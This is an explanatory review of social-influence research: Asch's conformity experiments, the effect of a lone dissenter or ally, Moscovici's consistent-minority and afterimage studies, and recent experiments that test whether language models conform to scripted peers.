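# How one persistent dissenter sways groups of language models and groups of people

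## What counts as a lone persuader and how influence is measured

Social influence is the change other people cause in what a person says, thinks or does. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied one form of it by setting a single member of a small group against all the others and recording who gives way. Since 2024, computer scientists have run versions of these experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers now often have several models work on one task and read each other's answers. Whether one stubborn member can sway such a group, and whether it sways models as it would sway people, depends a good deal on what a researcher counts as influence.

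The classic experimental setup for people comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which seven to nine students sit in a classroom and compare lines. The experimenter shows one card with a single line and another with three, and each student in turn says aloud which of the three matches the single line. The task is easy because the wrong lines differ from the right one by at least three quarters of an inch. In a group of eight, for example, seven students follow the experimenter's instructions, six by naming the same wrong line and one by naming the right line. The eighth believes the others are ordinary volunteers and has to answer in front of them.

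Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, recreated the same situation in text. One of their prompts contains a school science question in which a student proposes that a plant's mass will grow in proportion to its daily hours of light, and the model must say whether this is a conclusion, a hypothesis, a theory or a statement. Seven earlier participants' answers are listed below the options. Participant 4 chose "hypothesis", which is correct, and the other six chose "theory". In the last line, the researchers tell the model that it is its turn. They ran such prompts on twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026.

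### The parts a single dissenter can play

In both scenes one of the seven peers, the ally, disagrees with the other six, but nobody checks whether the ally wins them over. The researcher counts only the answers of the target, the newcomer who is either the eighth student or the model. Without the ally, the target would stand alone against everyone, so Asch calls the target "the dissenter". A target dissents successfully by giving the same answer in company as in private, and changes nobody's mind by doing so.

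A peer who names the right line is an ally, which Asch called a "partner". An ally gives the target's own correct answer against an otherwise united wrong majority, and the ally's effect shows in the target's answers. The definition excludes a peer who breaks the majority's unanimity without supporting the target, such as Asch's dissenter who picked a different wrong line and so contradicted both sides. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) cites a 1969 experiment by Vernon Allen and John Levine in which a partner who gave the subject's own answer lowered conformity on every type of item, while a more extreme dissenter lowered it only on some.

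A lone persuader is a group member who keeps arguing for or repeating a position, right or wrong, that all the others reject. Researchers record the majority's answers and count any change in them as minority influence. The same dissenter can be an ally in one experiment and a lone persuader in another, depending on whose answers are free to change.

Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, observed that research on conformity generally used instructed helpers as the majority and a real subject as the minority, while research on minority influence did the reverse. Instructed helpers cannot change their answers, so each kind of study could detect influence in only one direction. Serge Moscovici, who founded the study of minority influence, had suggested that both sides can influence each other at once, but by 1981 nobody had tested this idea.

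The two traditions also disagree about what should make a lone persuader effective. Latane and Wolf treat all influence as a product of the strength, closeness and number of its sources. For number alone they write I = sN^t, where I is the impact, N is the number of people pressing the same view, s is the impact of one person in that situation, and t is an exponent below one, so each additional person adds less than the one before. If t is one half, six people have about 2.45 times the impact of one, so a lone persuader facing six has less impact than they do, but far from a negligible amount. Moscovici held that numbers matter little and that influence comes from consistency, or giving the same position every time, which one person can manage more easily than a faction can.

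### Why a target gives way

A target can adopt the answer of others because it seems likely to be true, or because disagreeing is unpleasant. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called the first informational influence and the second normative influence. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect, to gain their approval or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but informational influence does not require other people. Someone who judges two lines by eye may well change their answer after learning that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees.

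To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard kept Asch's lines but changed the social setting. Some students sat face to face with three instructed peers. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers but that an accomplice controlled. Over 24 trials in which the peers answered wrongly, students who had made no prior commitment to an answer followed them 7.08 times on average face to face and 5.92 times behind partitions. A third set of students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they followed the peers 12.47 times on average. Because both sets sat behind partitions, Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence among people who now felt they belonged to a group. Even without face-to-face pressure, students made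 more errors than people judging alone, which points to informational influence, although Deutsch and Gerard concede that many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous.

Compliance is a change in what someone says without a change in their view, while conversion is a change in the view itself, which can surface later, in private or on related questions. Researchers usually tell the two apart by comparing public and private answers. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite an Asch-type experiment in which people followed the wrong majority on 43% of trials when they answered publicly and on 12.5% when they answered privately, while people under no group pressure erred on 1%. On the usual reading, the 30.5-point gap between public and private answers reflects normative influence, and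 the 11.5-point gap between private answers and the control reflects informational influence. However, the private figure may be too low, because a person who writes an answer down while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the majority for that reason.

Asking people privately about the same question can also miss a change that appears only in their other responses. In *Studies in Social Influence*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) define conversion as a shift to another view that the person may not be aware of, and they tested for it with a response on which subjects would not think to conform. Subjects saw a blue slide that another participant persistently called green, then reported the colour of the afterimage on a white screen. Blue leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and green a red-purple one, so a drift towards red-purple would suggest that subjects' perception had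 changed. Moscovici and Personnaz reported such a drift but called it more suggestive than firmly established.

With models, researchers vary the wording of the prompt rather than the physical setting. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was one of twenty people voting on which fruit to display, gave it a private preference for one fruit, and listed peers who preferred the other. To test normative influence, they told the model that the ballot was either named or anonymous. To test informational influence, they added that the peers had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models followed the peers more often when the ballot was named, but GPT-5.1 and the smaller Llama did not. This shows that telling a model its vote is named can change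 the vote, but it is weak evidence that the model wants to belong. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) uses "normative" and "informational" only to label two kinds of question and does not claim that a model feels pressure.

### What a group is for a language model

A scripted peer is a group member whose answers the experimenter fixes in advance. In human studies this is an instructed helper, and in model studies it is a few written lines. In a live group, every member responds freely to the others. A person in Asch's classroom sees and hears the others and knows that they are watching. When developers connect several language models, their software copies each model's output into the prompts of the others, so each model receives its peers' answers only as text. Soffer and colleagues conclude that a live peer's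 answer and a scripted one look identical to the target model.

The equivalence holds as long as the text is the same, but the text often differs. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, each scripted peer contributes only a single letter, whereas a live model may give reasons, hedge, or reply to an objection that the target has just raised.

Scripting the peers lets the experimenter control how many are wrong, whether they agree, and where in the list the ally appears. With live peers, all of this would vary with each peer's ability and the answers it had already read, so a difference between two targets might only reflect the peers they were given. Scripting also lets the experimenter repeat trials without earlier ones affecting later ones. Asch's students went through 18 trials in a row and remembered the earlier ones, whereas a model can be given each item in a new chat, with no memory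 of the others.

The drawback is that scripted peers never change their answers. This matters little in a study of targets and allies, but it is decisive in a study of lone persuaders, where the majority's answers are what the study measures. A researcher can script the persuader, but the others have to be live, or at least one of them has to be a real target who reads the persuader's words from within the majority. Researchers need a live group to observe a first convert helping to persuade the next.

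### The conformity rate

Researchers score conformity in people in two ways, as *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* notes: they count how often a person gives the majority's answer, or how often a person changes an initial answer to match it. Asch could use the simpler count because people matching these lines under ordinary conditions err less than 1% of the time. Models are less dependable. On a version of the line task drawn with rows of equals signs, the smallest models that Soffer and colleagues tested, with up to 4 billion parameters, solved only 48% of the items alone. The researchers therefore let each model answer every item by itself first, and keep only the items it gets right. These make up the scored trials, apart from a few unreadable answers that the researchers drop:

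conformity rate = scored trials answered with the majority's wrong answer ÷ all scored trials

Suppose, with invented counts, that a model answers 100 items correctly alone. It then answers the same items after seeing seven peers all give the same wrong answer, and it switches to that answer on 13 of them. Its conformity rate is 13 ÷ 100, or 13%. If it also picks a different wrong option on 4 items, those items stay in the denominator but do not count as conformity, so the rate is still 13% even though the model now has 17 wrong answers. Next, one of the seven peers becomes an ally by giving the correct answer, and the model switches to the majority's answer on 14 items. The conformity rate is now 14%, one percentage point higher than without the ally. The model could have stopped conforming on 5 of the original 13 items and started conforming on 6 others.

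Bito and colleagues use the term "conformity rate" differently, to mean the share of votes for the fruit the peers favored. Neither fruit is correct, so a high conformity rate in their study does not mean a high error rate, and the two kinds of percentage should not be compared directly.

### Answers without peers, and a human figure to match

A model can solve an item once without knowing the answer. If it guesses at random among four options, some guesses will be right, and those items will pass the filter. When it guesses again with peers in the prompt, it will pick the majority's wrong answer about a quarter of the time, so the formula will give a conformity rate of 25% even though the peers had no influence. Repeated trials without peers show how often the model would pick that answer anyway. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou put each multiple-choice question to a model 100 times alone and 100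 times for each size of peer group, then subtract how often it picks an answer alone from how often it picks that answer with peers. If a model picks a certain word in 20 of 100 trials alone and in 55 of 100 after five peers have chosen it (again invented counts), the peers account for 35 of the 55 percentage points.

Measuring a lone persuader's influence requires comparable groups without a persuader, since members of a live group may change their minds anyway. Suppose ten groups each contain one persuader and six others, and 9 of those 60 others end up on the persuader's side. If 4 of 60 members move to the same answer in the groups without a persuader, the influence is 5 in 60, or about 8 percentage points.

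Comparing models with people is also difficult because there is no single human rate of conformity. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment in Bern with 210 participants and five instructed peers per group. People followed the wrong majority on 33% of the line trials, and on 25% when correct answers earned money. On political statements, where no answer is correct, the rate was 38%. Franzen and Mader also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average of 25% on line trials. A model that conformed on 30% of trials could therefore seem more or less conformist than people, depending on which figure it was compared with.

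Soffer and colleagues compare their models' average conformity rate of 13.3% with the roughly 32% of Asch's students. But eight of their nine tasks are science and logic questions that Asch never asked, so part of the gap may come from the tasks. The effect of an ally is easier to compare because each group is measured against its own starting rate. With one ally, the rate fell from about 32% to 5.5% among Asch's students and rose from 13.3% to 14.1% among the models. Even so, the models' rate had less room to fall because it started lower.

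## Asch's conformity experiments and the effect of one dissenter, from 1951

Asch first reported the line experiments in 1951 and described them most fully in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). The people tested in this account were 123 white male students from three colleges, with an average age of 20.

### The procedure

One of the scripted peers invited each target, explaining that a study of visual judgment needed one more person. The others were already waiting when the target arrived. The peers left him the next-to-last seat, so that he would hear all but one of them before his turn without sitting anywhere conspicuous. Asch had told the peers to announce their answers clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the target, look straight at him or act surprised at what he said. Some asked the experimenter to repeat the instructions, so that the task would seem new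 to them too. The first speaker had the answers on a small card, and the others followed his lead.

The session lasted about 20 minutes and consisted of nine comparisons that the experimenter ran through twice without a pause. On the 6 neutral trials, the peers answered correctly. Asch put two of these at the start to make the peers seem trustworthy. On the 12 critical trials, all the peers named the same wrong line. Asch called the error moderate when they chose the wrong line closer to the correct length, and extreme when they chose the one farther from it. With a 3-inch standard line, for example, they chose a 3¾-inch line on one trial and a 4¼-inch line on another.

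A control group of 37 students wrote down their answers to the same comparisons without knowing anyone else's. On the critical trials, they made three errors in 444 judgments, and 35 of them made none. The targets, who sat among peers giving wrong answers, erred in 36.8% of their judgments. Because the control group hardly ever erred, Asch attributed every error by the targets to the majority, including errors that went in the majority's direction without matching its answer. The share of judgments that matched the majority's answer may therefore be a little lower than 36.8%.

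The peers made the targets more accurate on the neutral trials. Targets made 3 errors in 738 judgments, compared with 6 in 222 for the control group.

### Differences between people and between trials

Targets varied widely in how often they erred. The median was 3 errors in the 12 critical trials, but 29 of the 123 targets never erred, 35 erred at least eight times, and 6 erred every time. Asch also observed that targets usually continued as they had begun, whether by answering independently or by yielding to the majority.

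Error rates varied just as widely between trials, from 17.1% on the first critical trial to 54.5% on the fourth. When Asch repeated the same six comparisons in the second half, the rates hardly changed on four of them. This suggests that the lines mattered more than how long the target had been under pressure. Asch also tried to find an error so obvious that nobody would go along with it, but some targets still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches.

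Error rates did not differ significantly between the college where targets were most likely to know their peers and the other two. At the first college, the peers were often acquaintances of the target and sometimes friends, and targets erred on 33.4% of critical trials. At the others, where this was much rarer, they erred on 43.0% and 39.3%. The result puzzled Asch, who had seen the students at the first college react most deeply to the conflict.

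After each session the experimenter interviewed the target and explained the deception. Asch (1952), in *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments*, describes the targets' reactions to this disclosure as integral to the procedure. In the interviews, targets described both of the motives that Deutsch and Gerard would later name. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right, which is informational influence. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide, which is closer to normative influence. A few said they had yielded to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, a motive that has little to do with the peers.

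The interviews also showed that a target's answers did not reliably reflect what he believed. Many who yielded suspected that the others were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Some who never yielded had come to believe that the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so.

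### The number of opponents

Asch also varied the number of scripted opponents from 1 to 15. Errors rose steeply up to three opponents and then levelled off. Latane and Wolf's formula, I = sN^t, predicts instead that the first opponent has the largest impact. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) compares this formula with an S-shaped curve that the psychologists Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod proposed in 1984. Bond chose the constants so that the two curves give similar values for three opponents. In percentages, the first is I = 20N^0.46 and the second is I = 33 × exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.175)), where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. The second curve starts low, climbs quickly between one opponent and three, and flattens at 33%.

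| Opponents (N) | Errors reported by Asch | 20N^0.46 | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 38% | 32% |
| 6 | 35.2% | 46% | 33% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 49% | 33% |
| 9 | 35.1% | 55% | 33% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 70% | 33% |

Latane and Wolf's formula gives predictions that are too high at both ends. The S-shaped curve fits better, but Tanford and Penrod argued for it partly because it agreed with Asch's results, so the fit is not independent support. Bond also found that Asch's publications report different group sizes, which the table doesn't show. The largest majority is 16 people in the 1951 report and 10 to 15 in the 1952 version. The 1951 report also has 50 targets facing a majority of eight, a size that does not appear in the 1955 results.

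In the first row of the table, one peer who was plainly and repeatedly wrong raised the target's errors from under 1% to 3.6%. A lone persuader in a larger group would presumably have no more effect on judgments of lines like these, since every member of the majority would also hear the others give the right answer.

A single opponent may have little influence only when people meet face to face. In some later experiments, participants sat in separate booths and saw false signals of the others' answers, an arrangement known as the Crutchfield paradigm. Bond measured effects in standard deviations of the number of errors and adjusted them for differences between studies. Two face-to-face studies with a single opponent averaged −0.17, meaning no conformity. In the booths, the effect of a single opponent was 0.61 in one study with public answers and 0.40 in another with private answers.

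One explanation, which Bond takes from the psychologists Campbell and Fairey, is that people disagree with one other person all the time and feel little embarrassment about it, so normative pressure begins only when several others agree. But the first person's answer gives the most information, because later answers largely repeat it. A lone opponent would then have more effect where informational influence dominates, as it probably does in a booth. This is still a guess, because there is only one study in each cell.

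### One ally

Asch also tested what happened when the majority was not unanimous. In one version, a second real subject, who knew nothing of the arrangement, sat among the scripted peers. In another, Asch instructed one of the peers to answer correctly throughout. With such an ally, subjects erred only about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. In the 1951 figures, the error rate fell further, from about 32% to 5.5%, roughly a sixth of its original level. By contrast, Soffer and colleagues found that some language models conform more with an ally than without one.

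Replacing one of seven opponents with an ally leaves six, but the smaller opposition does not explain the ally's effect, because targets facing six unanimous opponents erred almost as often as those facing seven (35.2% and 37.1%). Targets spoke warmly of the ally and said that he had given them confidence. They denied that he was the reason for their independence, but the error rates make that hard to believe.

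Asch then tested what happened when targets lost their ally. The ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 targets were completely independent. Once the ally switched, the targets' errors rose immediately to about the level of targets who had never had an ally.

In another version, the ally instead left the room, having said earlier that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors also rose after he left, but less sharply. This is probably because leaving for an appointment, unlike changing sides, did not cast doubt on the answers the two had shared.

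In another variant, everyone answered correctly at first, then the peers switched to the wrong answers a few at a time until nobody agreed with the target on the sixth trial. Targets were almost always independent as long as anyone still agreed with them, and conformed much more once nobody did.

### Whether the ally has to be right

An ally both breaks the majority's unanimity and supports the target's own answer. Asch separated the two effects by using a dissenter who disagreed with both the majority and the target. Each comparison included two wrong lines, so the majority could choose either one and the dissenter the other.

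In the first arrangement, the majority chose the worse of the two wrong lines and the dissenter chose the better one. Errors fell by about a third. In the second, the majority chose the better wrong line and the dissenter chose the worse one. Errors fell to 9%, about a quarter of the usual 36.8%. A dissenter who was further from the truth than anyone else in the room reduced the targets' errors about as much as an ally who was right. With lines, breaking the majority's unanimity seems to be enough to reduce conformity. But the majority's answer also changed between the two arrangements, so the difference in errors can't be attributed to the dissenter alone.

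These two arrangements also bear on lone persuaders, because the dissenter alone held to a wrong answer that everyone else rejected. If targets would otherwise have erred on about 37% of trials, a fall of one third leaves about 25%. When the dissenter's line was the better of the two wrong ones, more than half of those remaining errors were on his line, and Asch concluded that he "largely controls the choice of errors". Some of them may have been compromises that targets would have made anyway, since his line lay between the majority's answer and the correct one. When his line was the worse one, he weakened the majority's influence, but no target chose his answer.

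Asch's finding with lines does not hold for every kind of question. In Allen and Levine's 1969 experiment, a dissenter more extreme than the majority reduced conformity only on some types of item. A later experiment, *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence*, found the same pattern among female undergraduates who received the group's answers through an electrical signalling apparatus. A dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both types of item in the study, but one who was even more wrong than the majority reduced it significantly only on visual items.

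A plausible explanation is that any disagreement on a visual item shows the target that people in the room see the lines differently, which is reason enough for the target to trust their own eyes. On a matter of opinion, people expect disagreement, and an extreme dissenter leaves the target as alone in their position as before. It is doubtful that the difference between normative and informational influence explains this. The later experiment put participants under both kinds of pressure, and the kind of pressure made no significant difference to how effective the two dissenters were. Its results matched the earlier data but, according to its summary, "cast doubt on the generality" of Allen and Levine's interpretation.

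### Replications, with and without payment

The basic conformity effect has held up well, though usually at a somewhat lower level than Asch reported. In a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Rod Bond and Peter Smith, conformity averaged 25% across 44 close replications. Bond later added studies of a single opponent to the same collection and analyzed 125 experiments from 62 reports. The average effect was 0.89 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 in Asch's own 1956 data.

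Half of these experiments date from 1966 or earlier, and 98 of the 125 took place in the United States. After Bond controlled for other differences between the studies, a study's date had no significant relation to the size of its effect. In face-to-face groups with public answers, each additional opponent beyond the second added only 0.057 standard deviations to the effect, and majorities of three to seven had broadly similar effects, as Asch had claimed. Franzen and Mader cite more recent studies that found error rates of 25% among 40 male students in Japan and 35% among 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

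Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern addressed an old objection, that Asch's students may have conformed because they lost nothing by answering wrongly and the task did not matter to them. Every participant received 20 Swiss francs, and a randomly chosen half received one franc more for each correct answer on the ten line trials, six of which were critical. Participants offered the bonus made, on average, half an error fewer on the six critical trials. The researchers told PsyPost, in *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), that they had thought Asch's findings overstated and had expected payment to eliminate the effect.

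Franzen and Mader call the 33% error rate among their unpaid participants "a perfect replication" of Asch's 36.8%, but the match is a little less impressive than it looks. Six of the ten trials used lines that differed only slightly, and no control group judged them alone, so some of the errors may have been honest misjudgments. Error rates also ranged from 10% to 47% across the critical trials, so different lines would have produced a different average. Almost nobody erred, though, on trials where the peers answered correctly.

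The effect of payment is less settled than the conformity effect itself, and a bonus of one franc is small. In a 1996 experiment on eyewitness identification that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the most accurate participants. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on easy items but increased it on hard ones. Both results make sense if people who want to be right rely on their own eyes when they can see the answer and on other people when they can't. In a later online study with 391 participants, paying people for correct answers to trivia questions made them more likely to pick the most popular answer.

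None of this work retests the effect of an ally on conformity. Franzen and Mader's scripted peers were always unanimous, and Bond excluded every experiment with a divided majority, reasoning that a single break in unanimity can more or less eliminate conformity.

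## Moscovici's experiments on consistent minorities, from 1969

Until the late 1960s, social psychologists mostly treated influence as something a majority does to a minority. Their explanation was that people depend on others for information and approval, and a larger group can supply more of both. Latane and Wolf point out that this explanation leaves little room for minority influence, because a minority lacks the size, status and power that would make others depend on it.

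Serge Moscovici thought that history contradicted the idea that influence runs only from the many to the few. If it did, groups could preserve their views but would hardly ever replace them. According to *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), he began by asking how a person or school of thought in science with no authority or credibility can sometimes convince everyone else. He also objected that conformity researchers assumed there was one correct view of the world and studied only how people adapt to it.

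Like Moscovici, Asch believed in minority influence, and he thought it potentially a more valuable subject than majority influence, according to Simply Psychology's educational web page *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*. In Asch's own experiments, a lone dissenter who chose a wrong line led targets to choose the same line in some of their errors.

Moscovici attributed the minority's influence to its consistency. He argued that someone who keeps giving the same unpopular answer and refuses every compromise creates a conflict that the others find hard to ignore, and that they come to see that person as confident and committed.

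### Blue slides called green

*Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969) tested this idea by reversing Asch's arrangement, so that the scripted peers were the minority. Each group had four real participants, all female students, and two scripted peers. Everyone first passed a colour vision test, so the participants could not later dismiss the peers as colour-blind. The group then saw 36 blue slides that differed only in brightness, and each member named the colour aloud.

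In the consistent condition, both peers said "green" on every slide. In the inconsistent condition, they said "green" on 24 slides and "blue" on 12, always agreeing with each other. Each control group had six real participants and no scripted peers.

Participants who heard the consistent pair answered "green" 8.42% of the time, or on about three of the 36 slides each. The rate was 1.25% with the inconsistent pair and 0.25% in the control groups, and the difference between these two rates was not significant. The inconsistent pair said "green" two thirds as often as the consistent pair, so if influence had depended only on the number of "green" answers participants heard, they would have answered "green" between 5% and 6% of the time. Answering "blue" on the other third of the slides removed nearly all of the pair's influence.

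Simply Psychology also reports that 32% of participants said "green" at least once. If this figure refers to the consistent condition, about two thirds never said "green", and those who did said it on roughly a quarter of the slides on average. Participants also heard one another's answers, so some may have followed another participant who had already said "green".

After the slides, each participant took part alone in what she believed was an unrelated experiment on training and vision. She named disks from the blue-green part of a standard colour test as either blue or green. Participants who had sat with the consistent pair used "green" for disks that people usually see as closer to blue. Those who had sat with the inconsistent pair did not differ from the control group. Moscovici and Personnaz add that the shift was more common among participants who had never said "green" in front of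 the group. If so, counting only public answers would have missed much of the pair's influence.

### Two dissenters, one dissenter and a majority

The minority in this experiment was two people, which is important for any claim about lone persuaders. Moscovici and Personnaz explain that this was deliberate, because participants could have attributed a single "green" to eccentricity or a misunderstanding of the task, whereas two people independently giving the same answer suggests that something about the slide is responsible. This reasoning is in tension with Moscovici's other argument, that one person can be more consistent, and therefore more persuasive, than a faction.

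A later experiment by Charlan Nemeth, Joel Wachtler and Jeffrey Endicott, published in 1977, did include a single dissenter. They placed one, two, three or four scripted peers with six real participants and had the peers call blue slides "blue-green". Latane and Wolf report that participants gave that answer significantly more often than a control group in all four conditions, including the one with a single peer. Three peers had significantly more influence than one or two, while the influence of four did not differ significantly from that of one, two or three.

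The lone persuader in that experiment had an easier case than the pair in 1969, since "blue-green" is a much more believable description of a blue slide than "green". Latane and Wolf also point out that participants answered publicly, so each one who switched sides changed the balance of the group. With four scripted peers and six participants, one convert split the group five to five.

In *Studies in social influence III*, Moscovici and Lage (1976) used the blue slides to compare minorities with majorities. The table shows their results, as reported by Butera and colleagues, alongside those from 1969.

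| Year | Scripted peers | "Green" answers by participants | Shift on the later colour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | None (control) | 0.25% | – |
| 1969 | Consistent pair | 8.42% | Yes |
| 1969 | Inconsistent pair | 1.25% | No |
| 1976 | Consistent pair | 10.07% | Yes |
| 1976 | Inconsistent pair | 0.75% | No |
| 1976 | Consistent majority | 40.16% | No |
| 1976 | Inconsistent majority | 12.07% | No |

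In public, the consistent majority had about four times the influence of the consistent pair. The inconsistent majority had only slightly more influence than the pair, so a majority also loses most of its influence when it wavers. But on the private colour test, only participants who had faced the consistent pair differed from the control group.

Moscovici and Personnaz themselves later objected that participants who had repeatedly heard the odd answer "green" might have picked up the word and used it for the disks in the colour test, without seeing them any differently. The 1976 results are some evidence against this explanation, because participants facing the consistent majority heard "green" from more people and said it far more often themselves, yet their answers to the colour test did not shift.

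A minority can also appear consistent by following a rule instead of repeating one answer. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, the blue slides were either bright or dim, and participants could name more than one colour. Some scripted pairs said "green" every time. Others followed a rule, for example "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones. Participants rated the pairs who followed a rule as more confident and more perceptive, and gave more "green" answers after hearing them. Butera and colleagues conclude that perceived consistency matters, rather than repetition as such. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that people who sometimes call a blue slide "green-blue" sound more reasonable than people who always call it "green".

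### Conversion theory

In 1980 Moscovici proposed conversion theory, named by analogy with religious conversion, to explain why majorities and minorities might have different effects. The theory assumes that any disagreement creates a conflict, and that people deal with the conflict differently depending on who disagrees with them.

When a majority disagrees with them, people assume that it is probably right. They wonder why they don't see what everyone else sees, and they compare their answer with the others' instead of looking at the slide again. The result is compliance, in which many people give way in public to end the disagreement but return to their own judgment when alone, because they have hardly reconsidered the slide.

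When a minority disagrees, people assume at first that it is wrong. If it persists and they can't easily explain it away, they start to wonder whether its view has some merit. They examine the slide or the argument to find out what the minority might be seeing. Meanwhile, they avoid agreeing openly, because that would make them deviants too. Later, when they judge alone, they may find that their own view has changed, which is called conversion.

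The theory therefore predicts that a minority will influence private answers more than public ones, and that its influence will be greater after it has left the room than while it is present. It also predicts that the minority will influence answers to related questions it never mentioned, where people can agree with it without risking the group's disapproval.

In 1985, Personnaz and Guillon directly studied what people attend to during a disagreement. They arranged discussions about abortion in which three participants who favoured abortion rights faced one scripted opponent, or one such participant faced three. The participants then listened to a recording of their discussion and reported what they had thought and felt at each point. Butera and colleagues report that, as the discussion went on, participants' negative thoughts and feelings turned increasingly to the content of the argument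 if they faced one opponent, and to their relations with the opponents if they faced three. This agrees with the theory, although people who reconstruct their thoughts from a recording may report what seems reasonable afterwards.

A minority can easily lose this advantage. Mugny (1984) used a task like Asch's and found, as Moscovici predicted, that the majority affected public answers while the minority affected only the less direct measure. Mugny then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions, and used a ruler to show them that lines that looked different in length were equal. Among these participants, the majority influenced both measures and the minority influenced neither. Once people had a reason to distrust their own eyes, they took the majority's agreement as evidence and treated the minority as mistaken. A lone persuader may therefore depend on others believing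 that they can judge the question for themselves.

### The afterimage dispute

The afterimage experiments were meant to show that a minority could change perception itself. Participants rated the colour of each afterimage from 1 (yellow) to 9 (purple), and ratings closer to purple would suggest that they saw the slide as greener. None of them knew that an afterimage has the complementary colour of the slide, so they could not adjust their answers to agree with anyone.

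In their first experiment, Moscovici and Personnaz paired each of 46 students at the University of Paris with one scripted peer, who called the slide "green" on every trial. The experimenter gave each student figures from supposed earlier studies in which either 18.2% of people had seen green, so that the peer represented a minority, or 81.8% had, so that she represented a majority. The students first judged the slides and afterimages privately, then named the slide's color aloud with the peer for 15 trials. They then gave private judgments twice more, once with the peer present and once after she had left for an urgent appointment.

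Very few students in either condition called the slide green in public, but the students' afterimages shifted towards purple when the peer represented a minority, and the shift was larger after she left. Nobody in this first experiment admitted to having been influenced. A second experiment with 14 students in each condition gave similar results. In the minority condition, the average rating rose from 5.10 before the peer spoke to 6.35 afterwards and 6.59 once she had left. In the majority condition, it fell slightly, from 5.06 to 4.85 and then 4.71.

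Two attempted replications appeared in the same issue of the journal. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980), in *The influence of the minority on perception*, failed to reproduce the overall effect. They found a shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment, and suggested that suspicion had made them look more closely at the slide. Doms and Van Avermaet found a shift with both a minority and a majority, so their results did not show the difference that the theory was supposed to explain.

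Butera and colleagues note that much of the original blue slide's light fell in the green range, so closer attention could produce a shift by making people see more green in it. Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, repeated the experiment with an unambiguously blue slide. If attention was responsible, afterimages should now move towards the complement of blue. They did, whether the peer represented a majority or a minority.

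In later experiments, reported in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm: a series of attempted replications* (1998), Martin also found that afterimage ratings drifted towards purple over the trials of a single phase. Moscovici and Personnaz's first experiment had five trials before the peer's influence and 15 immediately after it, so drift alone could have raised the later average. Drift cannot explain their second experiment, where every phase had five trials, or the difference between their majority and minority conditions. Martin still concluded that the method was not a valid test of conversion theory.

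In a note added before publication, Moscovici and Personnaz replied that Doms and Van Avermaet had confirmed their result for minorities, and that the majority's effect had appeared only once the peer had left. They also argued that even a complete refutation would not show that conformity and innovation are the same, because "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." This defence is weak, because they had designed the experiment to settle the question in the laboratory.

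These replications do not support the claim that a persistent minority changes what people see. The colour-test results from 1969 and 1976 don't rely on afterimages, but participants may have merely picked up a word without seeing the colours differently. Experiments on opinions give better support to the more modest claim that minorities change private and related judgments more than public ones. In one of these, Tafani and colleagues (2003) studied how people define drugs. A majority drew more open agreement than a minority, but the minority changed participants' underlying idea of what a drug is more than the majority did, and this change was still present ten days later.

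### Whether majorities only obtain compliance

The other half of conversion theory, that majorities change what people say but not what they think, is less well supported. Papastamou and Prodromitis (2019), in *Size Versus Intensity of Majority and Minority Consensus to a Persuasive Message*, identify a flaw in how Moscovici tested it. The scripted majority called blue slides green, so it was a majority in the room, but almost nobody outside would share its view. Its failure to convince anyone privately is therefore weak evidence about majorities that defend ordinary opinions.

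Majorities can persuade people. In four experiments that Diane Mackie published in 1987, participants heard a recorded debate about American military policy and then learned which side most students supported. Their private opinions moved towards the majority's position, as did their opinions on a related question, and the change lasted at least a week. Those who changed more had also thought more about the majority's arguments. Mackie proposed that people expect others to share their views, so they are surprised when a majority disagrees, and the surprise makes them think about its arguments.

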